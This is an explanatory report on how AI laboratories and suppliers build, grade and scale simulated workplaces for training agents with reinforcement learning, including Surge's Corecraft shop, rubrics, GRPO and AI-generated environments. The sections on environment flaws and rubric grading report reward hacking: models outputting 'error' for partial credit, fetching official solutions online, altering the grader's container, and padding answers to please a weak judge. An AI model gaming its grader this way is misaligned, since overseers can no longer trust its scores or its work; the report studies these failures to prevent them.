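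Laboratories also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they were doing "substantially more" of this. Building in-house saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their priorities secret, and they already employ the experts needed for environments that simulate AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI was building its own team to produce human data, while Anthropic bought from more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer. They think Anthropic wanted competition between suppliers to push prices down. At Google DeepMind, researchers in separate teams chose many of the environments and preferred coding and computer use.

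### Software companies that help and those that refuse

A software company knows its product's edge cases better than anyone copying it, so Salesforce could presumably build a better simulated Salesforce than a startup could. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think the partners probably help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the details. Google is better placed because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel expected Google to train its models on that behaviour eventually, and saw internal politics as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

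Other companies try to keep agents out. By early 2026 Amazon had sued Perplexity over a tool that shops on a user's behalf, and had blocked most AI agents from its site. Amazon has a commercial reason, since customers who shop through an agent can avoid its advertisements. Amazon can also bargain over access, and OpenAI was in talks to get it. A laboratory can still train a model on an imitation shop, but the skill is of little use at Amazon if Amazon blocks the agent. Restrictions can also make the imitation harder to build. Google, for instance, tightened its limits on automated collection from products such as Gmail, which a builder might want to copy.

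### Buying the records of real companies

Dwarkesh Patel had objected that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the work. Suppliers and laboratories have been buying such records for other kinds of job since 2025, and the trade grew quickly in 2026. A Chinese news report, 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), explains why buyers want them, using the example of a login fault at an ordinary company. The support ticket records that an employee can't log in, the Slack messages contain the engineers' discussion of the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code repository holds the repair. Together these records show how people did the job, as do the records of a disputed invoice.

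Failed startups were an early source of data. Surge buys it to build environments, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for files and messages. SimpleClosure, which helps startups close down, had handled more than 150 such deals since April. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge's work on environments, said one company's Slack history, if its conversations were varied and deep, could be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined.

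In the largest known sale of this kind, Google offered $10 million for the records of Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. The records included about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude health, drug-testing and disciplinary records, among others, and to let an independent assessor review the removal of identifying details. A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

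Brokers have started to approach companies that are still in business, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Offers in the pitches that WIRED saw ranged from $350,000 to $1.8 million. The founder of Warmly, a startup that HubSpot was about to acquire, refused Mercor's offer of up to $300,000 for the company's internal records.

The most ambitious buyer is micro1, a training company that had also bid for Spirit's records. It plans to spend $1 billion over twelve months buying and licensing company data to build environments. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants operating procedures, customer records, project histories and evidence of how teams reach decisions. In its announcement, micro1 said that real businesses have "exceptions that require judgment".

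Real records should help with that. Someone inventing a company might never think of a written procedure that lags two years behind the rule, but a thousand real companies probably have many versions of that problem. However, the records don't include a grader or a ledger that software can reset. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has published a test comparing training on real records with the alternatives. The prices therefore reflect expectations more than measured results.

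### Jobs that come late or not at all

Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped, and legal work 0.3%. Few examples involve personal care or skills that most jobs require, such as dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers prefer work they can specify in a prompt and check automatically.

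Public benchmarks are an imperfect guide to private training, and the gap may be smaller in the environments that laboratories buy. Suppliers hire lawyers and doctors, and the startups of 2026 have moved into finance and office administration. But the same convenience still matters there. Physical work has a separate supply chain. *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, for example, that the robotics startup microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working.

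This order probably differs from the order of need. Total wages measure what employers pay for work, which is a poor guide to how badly people need more of it. A county benefits office with a six-month backlog may need help more urgently than an investment bank. But the office's files are full of personal information and its software may be proprietary, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on either. The bank's work is also worth more to a laboratory that hopes to sell the finished agent. The order looks odd even by economic value, since management is well paid and largely digital.

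There are better reasons than convenience to start with programming. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software can speed up work in many other fields, and a model that writes good code can help build the next environments. If Amodei is right that varied practice produces general ability, practice in banking may make a model more useful to a benefits office. Workers may also be glad that laboratories pass over their occupation if the alternative is an agent that replaces them.

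The trade in company records also biases the simulations towards certain employers. Constantin reports that micro1 wants companies with more than 30 employees and established documentation, gives priority to the United States and accepts only material in English. A twelve-person firm in Portugal whose owner has never written down the approval rules meets none of these criteria. An agent deployed there will have had little practice with similar firms, so it will have to learn more of the job while working.

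## Building a simulated workplace and grading the work done in it

Laboratories and their suppliers rarely publish the environments they use to train models. Surge AI made an exception in February 2026 with Corecraft, a simulated computer parts shop. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the shop, graded the work and trained a model there, so outsiders can follow the process from the customer records to the final test results.

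### The shop and its tools

In Corecraft, the model works as a customer-support agent for a fictional online retailer. The simulation contains more than 2,500 records of 14 kinds, including customers, orders, products, support tickets, shipments and company policies. The records are linked, so a model handling a complaint about a broken fan can go from the ticket to the order, then to the shipment and the return policy.

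The model can read and change these records only through 23 tools, such as searchOrders and processReturn. A server inside the container carries out each call. If the model closes a ticket, the ticket stays closed until the rollout ends.

Adding records doesn't by itself make an environment better. Surge's builders started from the tasks and added records and tools to support them. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, explain that people with experience of the work filled in the details, because real companies' systems grow bit by bit without an overall design. The result is realistically untidy. Timestamps conflict, some records are incomplete, and a search returns at most ten results without warning that there are more. In one task, a customer asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which is written as one word in the database. Three models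 searched for the customer's spelling, found nothing and told her the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched again using product names.

A copy can still behave differently from the software it imitates. The method in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) avoids this by loading invented companies' rules and records onto a live business platform, so that the platform's own scripts run whenever the agent acts. Builders can do much the same with Odoo because it is open source. A startup that sells an imitation of Slack has to work out, without seeing Slack's code, how it handles every unusual case.

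### Writing tasks and rubrics

People with customer-support experience wrote Corecraft's tasks. The easiest tasks, such as counting the refunds in July 2025, need a single search. In a harder one, a customer has ordered a processor, a motherboard and memory that don't work together, and an employee wants to know the cheapest fix.

Surge AI gives another example on its website. An employee asks whether a customer can still return a new PC with a cooling fault. The shop accepts returns within 21 days of delivery, and the date is 1 December. The order record lists the PC as "delivered" but gives no date. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, apparently inferred a delivery date of 5 November from the digits of the shipment number and wrote an email refusing the return. The shipment record, which the model could have found with a different tool, shows that the PC arrived on 13 November, so the customer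 had three days left to return it.

To grade such a task, the expert writes a *rubric*, a list of statements that a judge can check one at a time. A rubric for the faulty PC might require the answer to give the right delivery date, state that a return is still possible, mention the 36-month warranty, summarise the relevant help article and put all this in an email to the customer. After each rollout, an AI model reads the agent's final response and marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the share that the response meets:

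$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{criterion } c \text{ met}]$$

Here *C* is the set of criteria and |*C*| is their number, so a response that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8. When Surge reports a pass rate, it counts a task as passed only if the response meets every criterion.

The softer score helps in training because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but it weights all criteria equally. An email that gets everything right except whether the customer may return her PC would also score 0.8, although that was her main question.

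Another weakness of grading the final response is that an agent can claim work it hasn't done. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, therefore recommend comparing the database before and after the work wherever the task should have changed it, and using the agent's messages only for things the database can't show. If a customer asks for a refund, for example, the grader should check that the database records one. The comparison matters little when she only asks for a delivery date, because answering her doesn't change the database.

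Writing tasks takes a lot of time. *Anchor* reports that the 175 tasks in *TheAgentCompany*, an earlier simulation of a software firm, took roughly 3,000 person-hours, or about 17 hours each. Mercor employed more than 40 accountants to build APEX-Accounting, a test of bookkeeping and month-end work described in *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (2026). The accountants invented ten companies, each frozen at the moment when its accountant closes the month's books, and wrote 100 tasks from the companies' files. They then solved the tasks, which produced the rubrics and showed that the tasks were possible.

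The rubrics in APEX-Accounting have 13.7 criteria on average, and Mercor reports that its AI judge agrees with expert graders 97% of the time. If that figure refers to single criteria and the errors are independent, the judge agrees with the experts on every criterion in an average-length rubric only about two times in three (0.97^13.7 ≈ 0.66).

Builders can also start from work that people have already given to agents. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned records of real workplace sessions into 852 repeatable tasks by recovering the files and rewriting the requests. This avoids relying on an expert's memory of what the job involves. But the sessions contain confidential material, so Zhong and colleagues can't publish the tasks, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

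### Turning scores into training

Surge trained its model with GRPO, which is short for *group relative policy optimisation*, and ran every task 16 times. In its usual form, the algorithm gives rollout *i* an *advantage* of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Choices in rollouts with positive advantages become more probable, and those in rollouts with negative advantages less so.

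Suppose two of the 16 emails about the faulty PC meet all five criteria, six meet four, and eight meet two. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.23.

| Criteria met | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 1.0 | +1.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 of 5 | 8 | 0.4 | −1.0 |

The six near misses have positive advantages, so this update makes the model more likely to write emails like them, even if they all wrongly refuse the return. Once the model improves enough to raise the average above 0.8, the same email will get a negative advantage.

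GRPO also gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, even a lucky guess or a pointless search, so it doesn't isolate which step earned the reward. Over thousands of rollouts, useless steps should appear about as often in good attempts as in bad ones, so their effects should roughly cancel.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory. In the SemiAnalysis report *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) noted that GRPO was popular in open research but expected the large laboratories to keep using private variants of PPO.

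### Getting the difficulty right

If all 16 emails get the same score, every $r_i$ equals $\bar r$ and all the advantages are zero, which is why such a group teaches the model nothing. This can happen easily when a task is hard and the grader gives no partial credit. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent rollouts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a pass rate of 2% and 64 rollouts, this is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

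| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table helps explain why practitioners gave Barber and Denain a minimum success rate of 2–3%. Below that rate, most of the computation goes into groups in which every rollout fails. A developer can compensate by running more rollouts, but that takes more computation.

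Practitioners also worry that a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible. One founder wanted a second expert to solve any such task, without seeing the answer, before anyone trained a model on it. A few tasks at 0% can be useful if they are known to be solvable, because the model may learn to do them after practising on easier ones. One person suggested a mix of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%. This works best if the tasks share skills, which one researcher asked for.

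Some developers discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The model could still learn from the task at that rate, since all 16 attempts in a group would succeed only about once in 300 times. Developers presumably discard it because the model has less left to learn there and harder tasks make better use of the same computation. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on 147 environments at the company General Reasoning and automated the choice among them. Their software picked an environment more often while its scores were changing and less often once they levelled off.

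Partial credit makes hard tasks more useful for training. In a later training run with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Surge AI found that only 16.8% of tasks produced any reward when a response had to meet every criterion. Rewarding each response for the share of criteria it met raised this to 82.7%. The model probably still learned nothing from some of those tasks, because when every response in a group meets the same two criteria, they all earn the same reward and there is no difference to learn from.

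### The Corecraft experiment

Surge trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 357 billion downloadable weights, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. Surge randomly split the tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing, and went through the training tasks once. It then also tested the model on three outside benchmarks. BFCL measures whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-Bench Retail simulates customer service at another shop, and Toolathlon has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, such as grading students' assignments or managing servers.

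| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 test tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.39 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |

On the Corecraft test, the trained model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 33.49%, and matched GPT-5.1. The comparison favours the trained model, because it had practised a thousand tasks in the same shop with the same tools and the other models had not. Mehta and colleagues compared rollouts from before and after training and found that the model had become better at doing steps in the right order, applying time limits and writing complete replies.

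The gain on Corecraft is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 150 independent tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the true improvement could be anywhere from 1 to 22 points. The actual uncertainty is likely smaller, because Surge used the same tasks before and after training and seems to have averaged several attempts at each (25.37% of 150 is not a whole number).

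The test tasks also come from the same simulated shop as the training tasks, so a higher score could mean that the model has become better at customer support or only that it has become familiar with Corecraft. The outside benchmarks are more informative here, and they have their own graders, so the model couldn't have improved on them just by learning what Surge's judge rewards. The Toolathlon result is the most impressive because its tasks are so different. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. It also took an average of 33 turns per task, up from 28, so some of the improvement may come from persistence, which would still be useful in most jobs. The result on τ²-Bench is less surprising because that benchmark also simulates a retail help desk.

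It is unclear what caused the model's gain. Mehta and colleagues at Surge credit Corecraft's realism, variety and expert rubrics, but they did not train a second copy of the model on a cruder environment for comparison. Practice with any set of tools might have produced much of the gain. They list that comparison as future work, along with longer training and other base models.

The study covers one environment and one model, and Surge sells environments, so it had a reason to publish a success. Surge has since reported other successes. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon, though Surge designed the training tasks with Toolathlon in mind. The blog that published Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of tests of professional work, lists further gains for Kimi K2.7 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. The evidence now covers several models, but these later results also come from Surge.

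Mercor (2026), which is also a vendor, raised another Qwen model's score from 16.11% to 27.29% on its own benchmark of professional tasks. It published the training script, weights and test records, so others can at least try to reproduce the result.

### How environments go wrong

A simple mistake in an environment can waste a lot of training. Someone at a laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that builders often "vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they let an AI model write a copy of a real website without much checking. A button in the copy may do nothing, or a search may miss half the records. The model being trained then either fails whatever it does or learns to work around faults that the real website doesn't have.

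Even when a simulated workplace runs correctly, its grader can be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a manual check of 20 randomly chosen environments. One had a wrong expected answer, and five more required formatting, such as particular spacing, that the instructions didn't make clear. That sample is small, but much larger audits of programming tests have found similar problems. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject valid solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the previous version.

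Graders can also be too lenient, which allows *reward hacking*, or getting the reward without doing the task. Patel and AJ give an old example from robotics. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead.

Partial credit is helpful for hard tasks, but it could reward carelessness with invoices in the same way. In *AGIBenchmark*, the agent passes only if the whole ledger is right. Suppose a builder instead gave partial credit for each invoice, and four of the six matched. A model that posted all six without reading anything would then score 67%.

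GRPO can strengthen a rare trick quickly. If the model cheats in one rollout out of 16 and scores 1, while the other 15 score 0, the cheating rollout's advantage is about +3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size. An honest solution to a hard task would get the same advantage if it were the only success, because GRPO computes advantages from the scores alone. A loophole in the grader therefore trains the model to cheat, whereas wrongly rejecting good work only limits what it learns.

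*Avalon-M1* contains an unusually frank record of such problems. Zarov and colleagues checked their environments before training but still had to make 305 fixes in 114 of them during the run. They found many of the flaws only because the model exploited them.

| Problem | Environments repaired | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal the answer | 60 | Text from the reference solution appears in the tool results |
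| Crashes and time-outs | 49 | Rollouts end with an error |
| Wrong grading or impossible tasks | 34 | Correct work scores badly, or nobody ever passes |
| One fixed answer earns much of the score | 16 | Many rollouts get exactly the same score |
| Files or websites contain the solution | 14 | The model looks outside the material for the task |

In one environment, for example, the model had to write a program that runs a certain kind of code. A program that always printed "error" earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with that result. The general remedy is to test the grader before training with lazy strategies, such as always answering yes or handing in nothing, and adjust the scoring until they earn about zero.

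Repairing an environment doesn't always stop a model from cheating. Some programming environments contained a project's later history, including the official solution to the bug the model had to fix. After Zarov and colleagues removed the history from one of them, the model fetched the solution from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from cheating. Cutting off the internet would have stopped this, but some tasks require internet access to install software. General Reasoning therefore wrote rules for which sites and files each environment could reach.

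If the software gives a crashed rollout a score of zero, it counts as a bad attempt in training. Long, thorough rollouts may crash more often than short ones, in which case the model gradually learns to be less thorough.

Builders should also keep the grader out of the model's reach. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran their tests in a container that the agent could alter, then accepted the result. Zarov and colleagues keep the reference answers for their environments on another computer, and add hidden tests to the model's container only when the model submits its work.

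Nobody outside the laboratories knows how common such defects are in the environments they buy. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) mentions a search that found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968 public command-line tasks, about one in six. Fewer outsiders have examined private tasks, though laboratories have good reason to check the ones they buy. The people Barber and Denain interviewed called resistance to hacking the most important quality of an environment. One founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations", even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year. Cheating in training is also a safety concern, since it may teach a model to seek reward in other settings.

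Every environment needs this kind of checking, so covering the many less common jobs one at a time is expensive. Programs can take over some of the building and testing, but someone still has to know what good work looks like.

### Work without a single right answer

Checking whether an invoice matches has a yes-or-no answer, but two good lawyers will write different memos about the same contract. Developers used to doubt that reinforcement learning could work for tasks like writing memos. Rubrics made it possible, because an AI judge can check whether a memo covers the termination clause even without a correct memo to compare it with. OpenAI, for instance, had more than 260 doctors write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Patel and AJ expected this approach to open up many new fields.

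The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), working at Scale AI, studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to answer medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and makes many mistakes, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then graded the answers again with the same rubrics.

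With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. At the first measurement, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and this share rose to 65% by the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied what was required, or said anything on the right topic. An expert can prevent some of these mistakes by putting one fact in each criterion, as Surge tried to do for Corecraft.

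The other problem remained even with a better judge. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. Training had made the answers more complete, but it had also lowered their factual correctness by 0.85 points and their conciseness by 2.91 points on a seven-point scale.

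The model probably learned to say more because rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily require an answer to mention a side effect, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might say. The evidence is limited because the model was small, the judges were AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once. They also didn't test whether changing the balance of criteria would fix the problem.

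A rubric that lists only what a response must contain can miss unwanted extra work, as an example from Corecraft shows. An employee asks whether a customer qualifies for the shop's Platinum tier and wants product recommendations for her only if she doesn't. GPT-5.2 correctly found that she qualifies, then made 11 more tool calls and wrote her a promotional email anyway, with products "priced > $0.00". If the rubric required only the right tier and total, this response would get full marks. To penalize the email, the expert has to foresee it and add a criterion against it.

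*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the judge's side of the problem as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

The judge's score *J* consists of the response's true quality, a bias *B* and random noise ε. The bias might be toward long answers, flattery or claims by the model that it has checked its work. If the judge gives every response 0.1 too much, GRPO removes the excess when it subtracts the group's average score. But if the judge gives long responses 0.1 more than short ones, the difference remains and the model learns to write longer responses.

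This suggests a way to detect hacking during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the responses every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a sign that the model is learning to please the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The paper proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

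Graders can also make some errors disqualifying. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a legal benchmark in which three judges check each piece of work against its criteria and against the source documents. Work that contains a significant fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. A similar rule would suit the email that refused a valid return, though a training run with many such rules would have more groups in which every attempt scores zero.

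None of these methods can supply a standard the expert doesn't know. A rubric can require a polite apology to a customer whose order is late, but one shop owner may want three sentences and a discount code, while another never gives discounts.

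## Using AI systems to produce environments in bulk

Surge used 1,000 tasks to train a model for one job in one shop. At that rate, the 923 occupations for which O*NET lists tasks would need 923,000. If each took about 17 hours to write, as in *TheAgentCompany*, writing them all would take almost 16 million hours, or a year's work for about 7,800 people. Skills that transfer between occupations would reduce the total, and developers are also trying to save labour by having AI models build the environments.

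A model can write a program that imitates a piece of software, generate the software's responses itself, or alter an environment that people have built.

### Writing the software as a program

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from two public collections of tasks for tool-using models. A language model picks out the tasks that imply software with changeable records, such as an order system, and infers what that software would be. After removing near-duplicates, the model plans each application's records, rules and operations and writes the application as a Python program. For example, the program for an accounting environment would store orders and receipts and include a function that posts an invoice.

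Two more models then test the program. One, which can't see the code, sends requests, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code, the response and any changes to the records, and decides whether the tool behaved as intended. Song and colleagues ran 100 such requests per environment and discarded any environment that passed fewer than 85% of them. The 191 they kept have about 19 tools each, and each could still have given up to 15 faulty responses.

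To create tasks, a model fills the application with data and invents an assignment that fits the data. It then breaks the assignment into a checklist and writes a small function for each item that inspects the final records. The reward is the share of functions that return "true", so the agent can take any route to the result. This method produced about 7,000 tasks. Model fees average $1.02 per environment and about six cents per task, so the whole collection would cost around $640. Testing accounts for three-quarters of the cost of an environment.

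Song and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on the collection, first to imitate a larger model's work in 140 of the environments, then with reinforcement learning in the other 51. The table shows the scores of the 8-billion-weight version on three outside tests of tool use.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 |
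| Tau-Bench | 38.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 |

Imitation accounts for more than half of the gain on BFCL and nearly all of it on ACEBench, so part of what the model learned came from a stronger model rather than its own practice. But reinforcement learning alone also raised the BFCL score, to 37.6. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, got slightly worse on Tau-Bench during reinforcement learning.

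A weakness of this method is that nothing proves a task can be solved. Other builders require a worked solution. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a task only if

$$v(D_0) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v(D_{\text{solved}}) = 1$$

Here *v* is the grader, $D_0$ is the starting data and $D_{\text{solved}}$ is the data after the reference solution has run. The first condition removes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and the second removes tasks whose reference solution fails. The filter can't detect a mistake that the solution and the grader share. For example, if the same model writes a solution that posts a bill for forty chairs when thirty-six arrived and a grader that accepts this as correct, the task passes.

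### Letting a model play the software

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, don't use the program or the database. They give OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the tools, the format of their responses, one example session and everything that has happened so far. When the agent asks for a customer's details, o4-mini makes up a plausible email address and date of birth. At the end, o4-mini also decides whether the agent completed the task and awards 1 or 0.

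Li and colleagues used OfficeBench, a test that involves documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email, to compare this with practice in real software. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first trained to imitate example sessions, then practised on tasks that need one application. It was tested on tasks that need two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
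| Then practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then practice with o4-mini as the environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, agents learn more from the invented software than from the real software. Li and colleagues think this is because o4-mini gives better feedback. When an action fails, the real environment returns a short, fixed error message, whereas o4-mini might return a message that a meeting overlaps with the lunch break, so the agent can correct its mistake and earn a reward. The difference is small, though. The two test sets seem to contain 51 and 55 tasks, since most of the reported scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of those totals, so the difference would be about two tasks in one set and three in the other.

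The simulator's only memory is the text of the session. If it generates a goods receipt for thirty-six chairs but shows forty when the agent checks again, the correct decision about the invoice changes during the task. The final reward does not protect against such inconsistencies, because the same model assigns it.

*SynthTools* (2025) deals with part of this problem by testing whether a model can imitate each tool reliably and dropping those it can't. It still produced 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a mixture of live online services, tools written in Python, and a model that stands in only for software that is hard to reproduce. A mixture seems sensible for office work too, because a ledger has to give the same figures every time, but a simulated colleague answering questions about an invoice can vary the wording.

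### Altering an environment that already exists

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, leave the original software and its grader alone and put a layer of code between them and the agent. The layer can do three things:

- A "Stage" carries out some actions before the agent starts. In a household game, for instance, it hides the mug the agent needs in a closed drawer.
- A "Contract" changes what the agent can do or see. In a programming task, it can refuse a submission until the agent has run the tests.
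- A "Chain" joins two tasks into one, and the agent succeeds only if it completes both.

A language model tailors the first two kinds of change to a particular agent. It reads the agent's successful and failed attempts, identifies a weakness, writes a change that exposes it, and has the agent try again. It keeps the change if the task is now difficult but still possible, and otherwise revises or rejects it. If an agent tended to post an invoice twice after an ambiguous "submitted" message, the model could make that message appear every time. The original grader still scores the attempt, so correctness depends on a check written by people, not by the model.

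Huang and colleagues took the same number of practice environments from each of three sources and compared the sources using SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Without practice, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 47.67% of the tasks.

| Source of 300 environments | Success after practice |
|---|---|
| Generated by SWE-smith, a tool that makes programming tasks | 50.37% |
| Original benchmark, unmodified | 52.13% |
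| Original benchmark, altered for the agent | 54.79% |

This experiment gave the agent 15 short written skills drawn from the practice sessions, such as running the relevant tests before and after a repair, and did not change the model's weights. It is therefore evidence about which environments produce useful written skills, and only indirectly about reinforcement learning.

The methods were matched only on the number of environments, because altering an environment takes extra attempts to find a weakness and test the change. In the household game, the method used 228 million tokens and a rival generator used 64 million, although the rival only simulated its rollouts. In a web-browsing test, the totals were almost the same.

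The lead over unmodified environments is also about as large as the variation between runs in Huang and colleagues' main experiment. But they found a lead of 2.7 to 3.7 points with each of four models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

A separate experiment did use reinforcement learning, with mixed results. After practice in altered versions of the household game, the success rate on familiar kinds of task was 87.9%, compared with 81.4% after practice in the originals. On unfamiliar kinds, it was slightly lower, at 88.8% compared with 89.6%. In a simulated web shop, success rose from 66.0% to 67.4%.

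Altering environments requires a resettable environment to start from, so it is little help for an occupation that nobody has simulated. An agent can also learn only a limited amount from each environment. By the third round of the programming experiment, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the training tasks, and every attempt to make those tasks harder either changed nothing or made them impossible. A developer can combine building and altering environments. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a pipeline for coding tasks that builds new environments from raw material and also updates ones that have passed their checks, for example by introducing faults.

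### How many environments laboratories disclose

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the clearest figures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that receives a category, such as planning a trip, and collects data from the internet into a database. The agent writes tools for searching the data, proposes an easy task with a solution and a grader, and then makes the task harder step by step. The solution may use only the tools, so it can't read the answer directly from the database. DeepSeek kept a task only if its model succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

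Those tasks made up only about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks that DeepSeek lists. The rest involved real tools for searching the web, repairing code or running calculations. The invented tasks still seem useful. When DeepSeek trained a model on them alone by reinforcement learning, the model improved on three outside tests of tool use, whereas training only on search and code did not help on those tests.

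*GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model's developers built more than 10,000 programming environments from real bug reports and fixes in thousands of code repositories. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline and another that creates environments by planting bugs in working code.

Research projects publish comparable numbers. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports 1,000 environments built from a list of 100 scenario names, and *MintAct* (2026) used a coding agent to build imitations of phone and desktop applications. *EnvSched* (2026) reports smaller numbers for EnvFactory, at 85 environments and 953 tasks.

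| Project | Environments | Tasks | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 | | Real code repositories |
| *SynthTools* | 6,800 | 79,925 | Tools played by a model |
| *MintAct* | 3,348 | About 16,300 | Imitation phone and desktop applications |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | 4,417 | Generated databases and tools |
| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 | 10,000 | Generated programs with databases |
| Song and colleagues | 191 | About 7,000 | Generated programs |

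The projects count different things as one environment, so their totals can't be used to rank them. The environments also vary widely in quality. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a check of 14,399 environments for command-line work. An AI judge removed flawed ones, and a capable agent then attempted the rest. Only about 3,500 were both sound and solvable for that agent.

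### Tidy companies and repeated tasks

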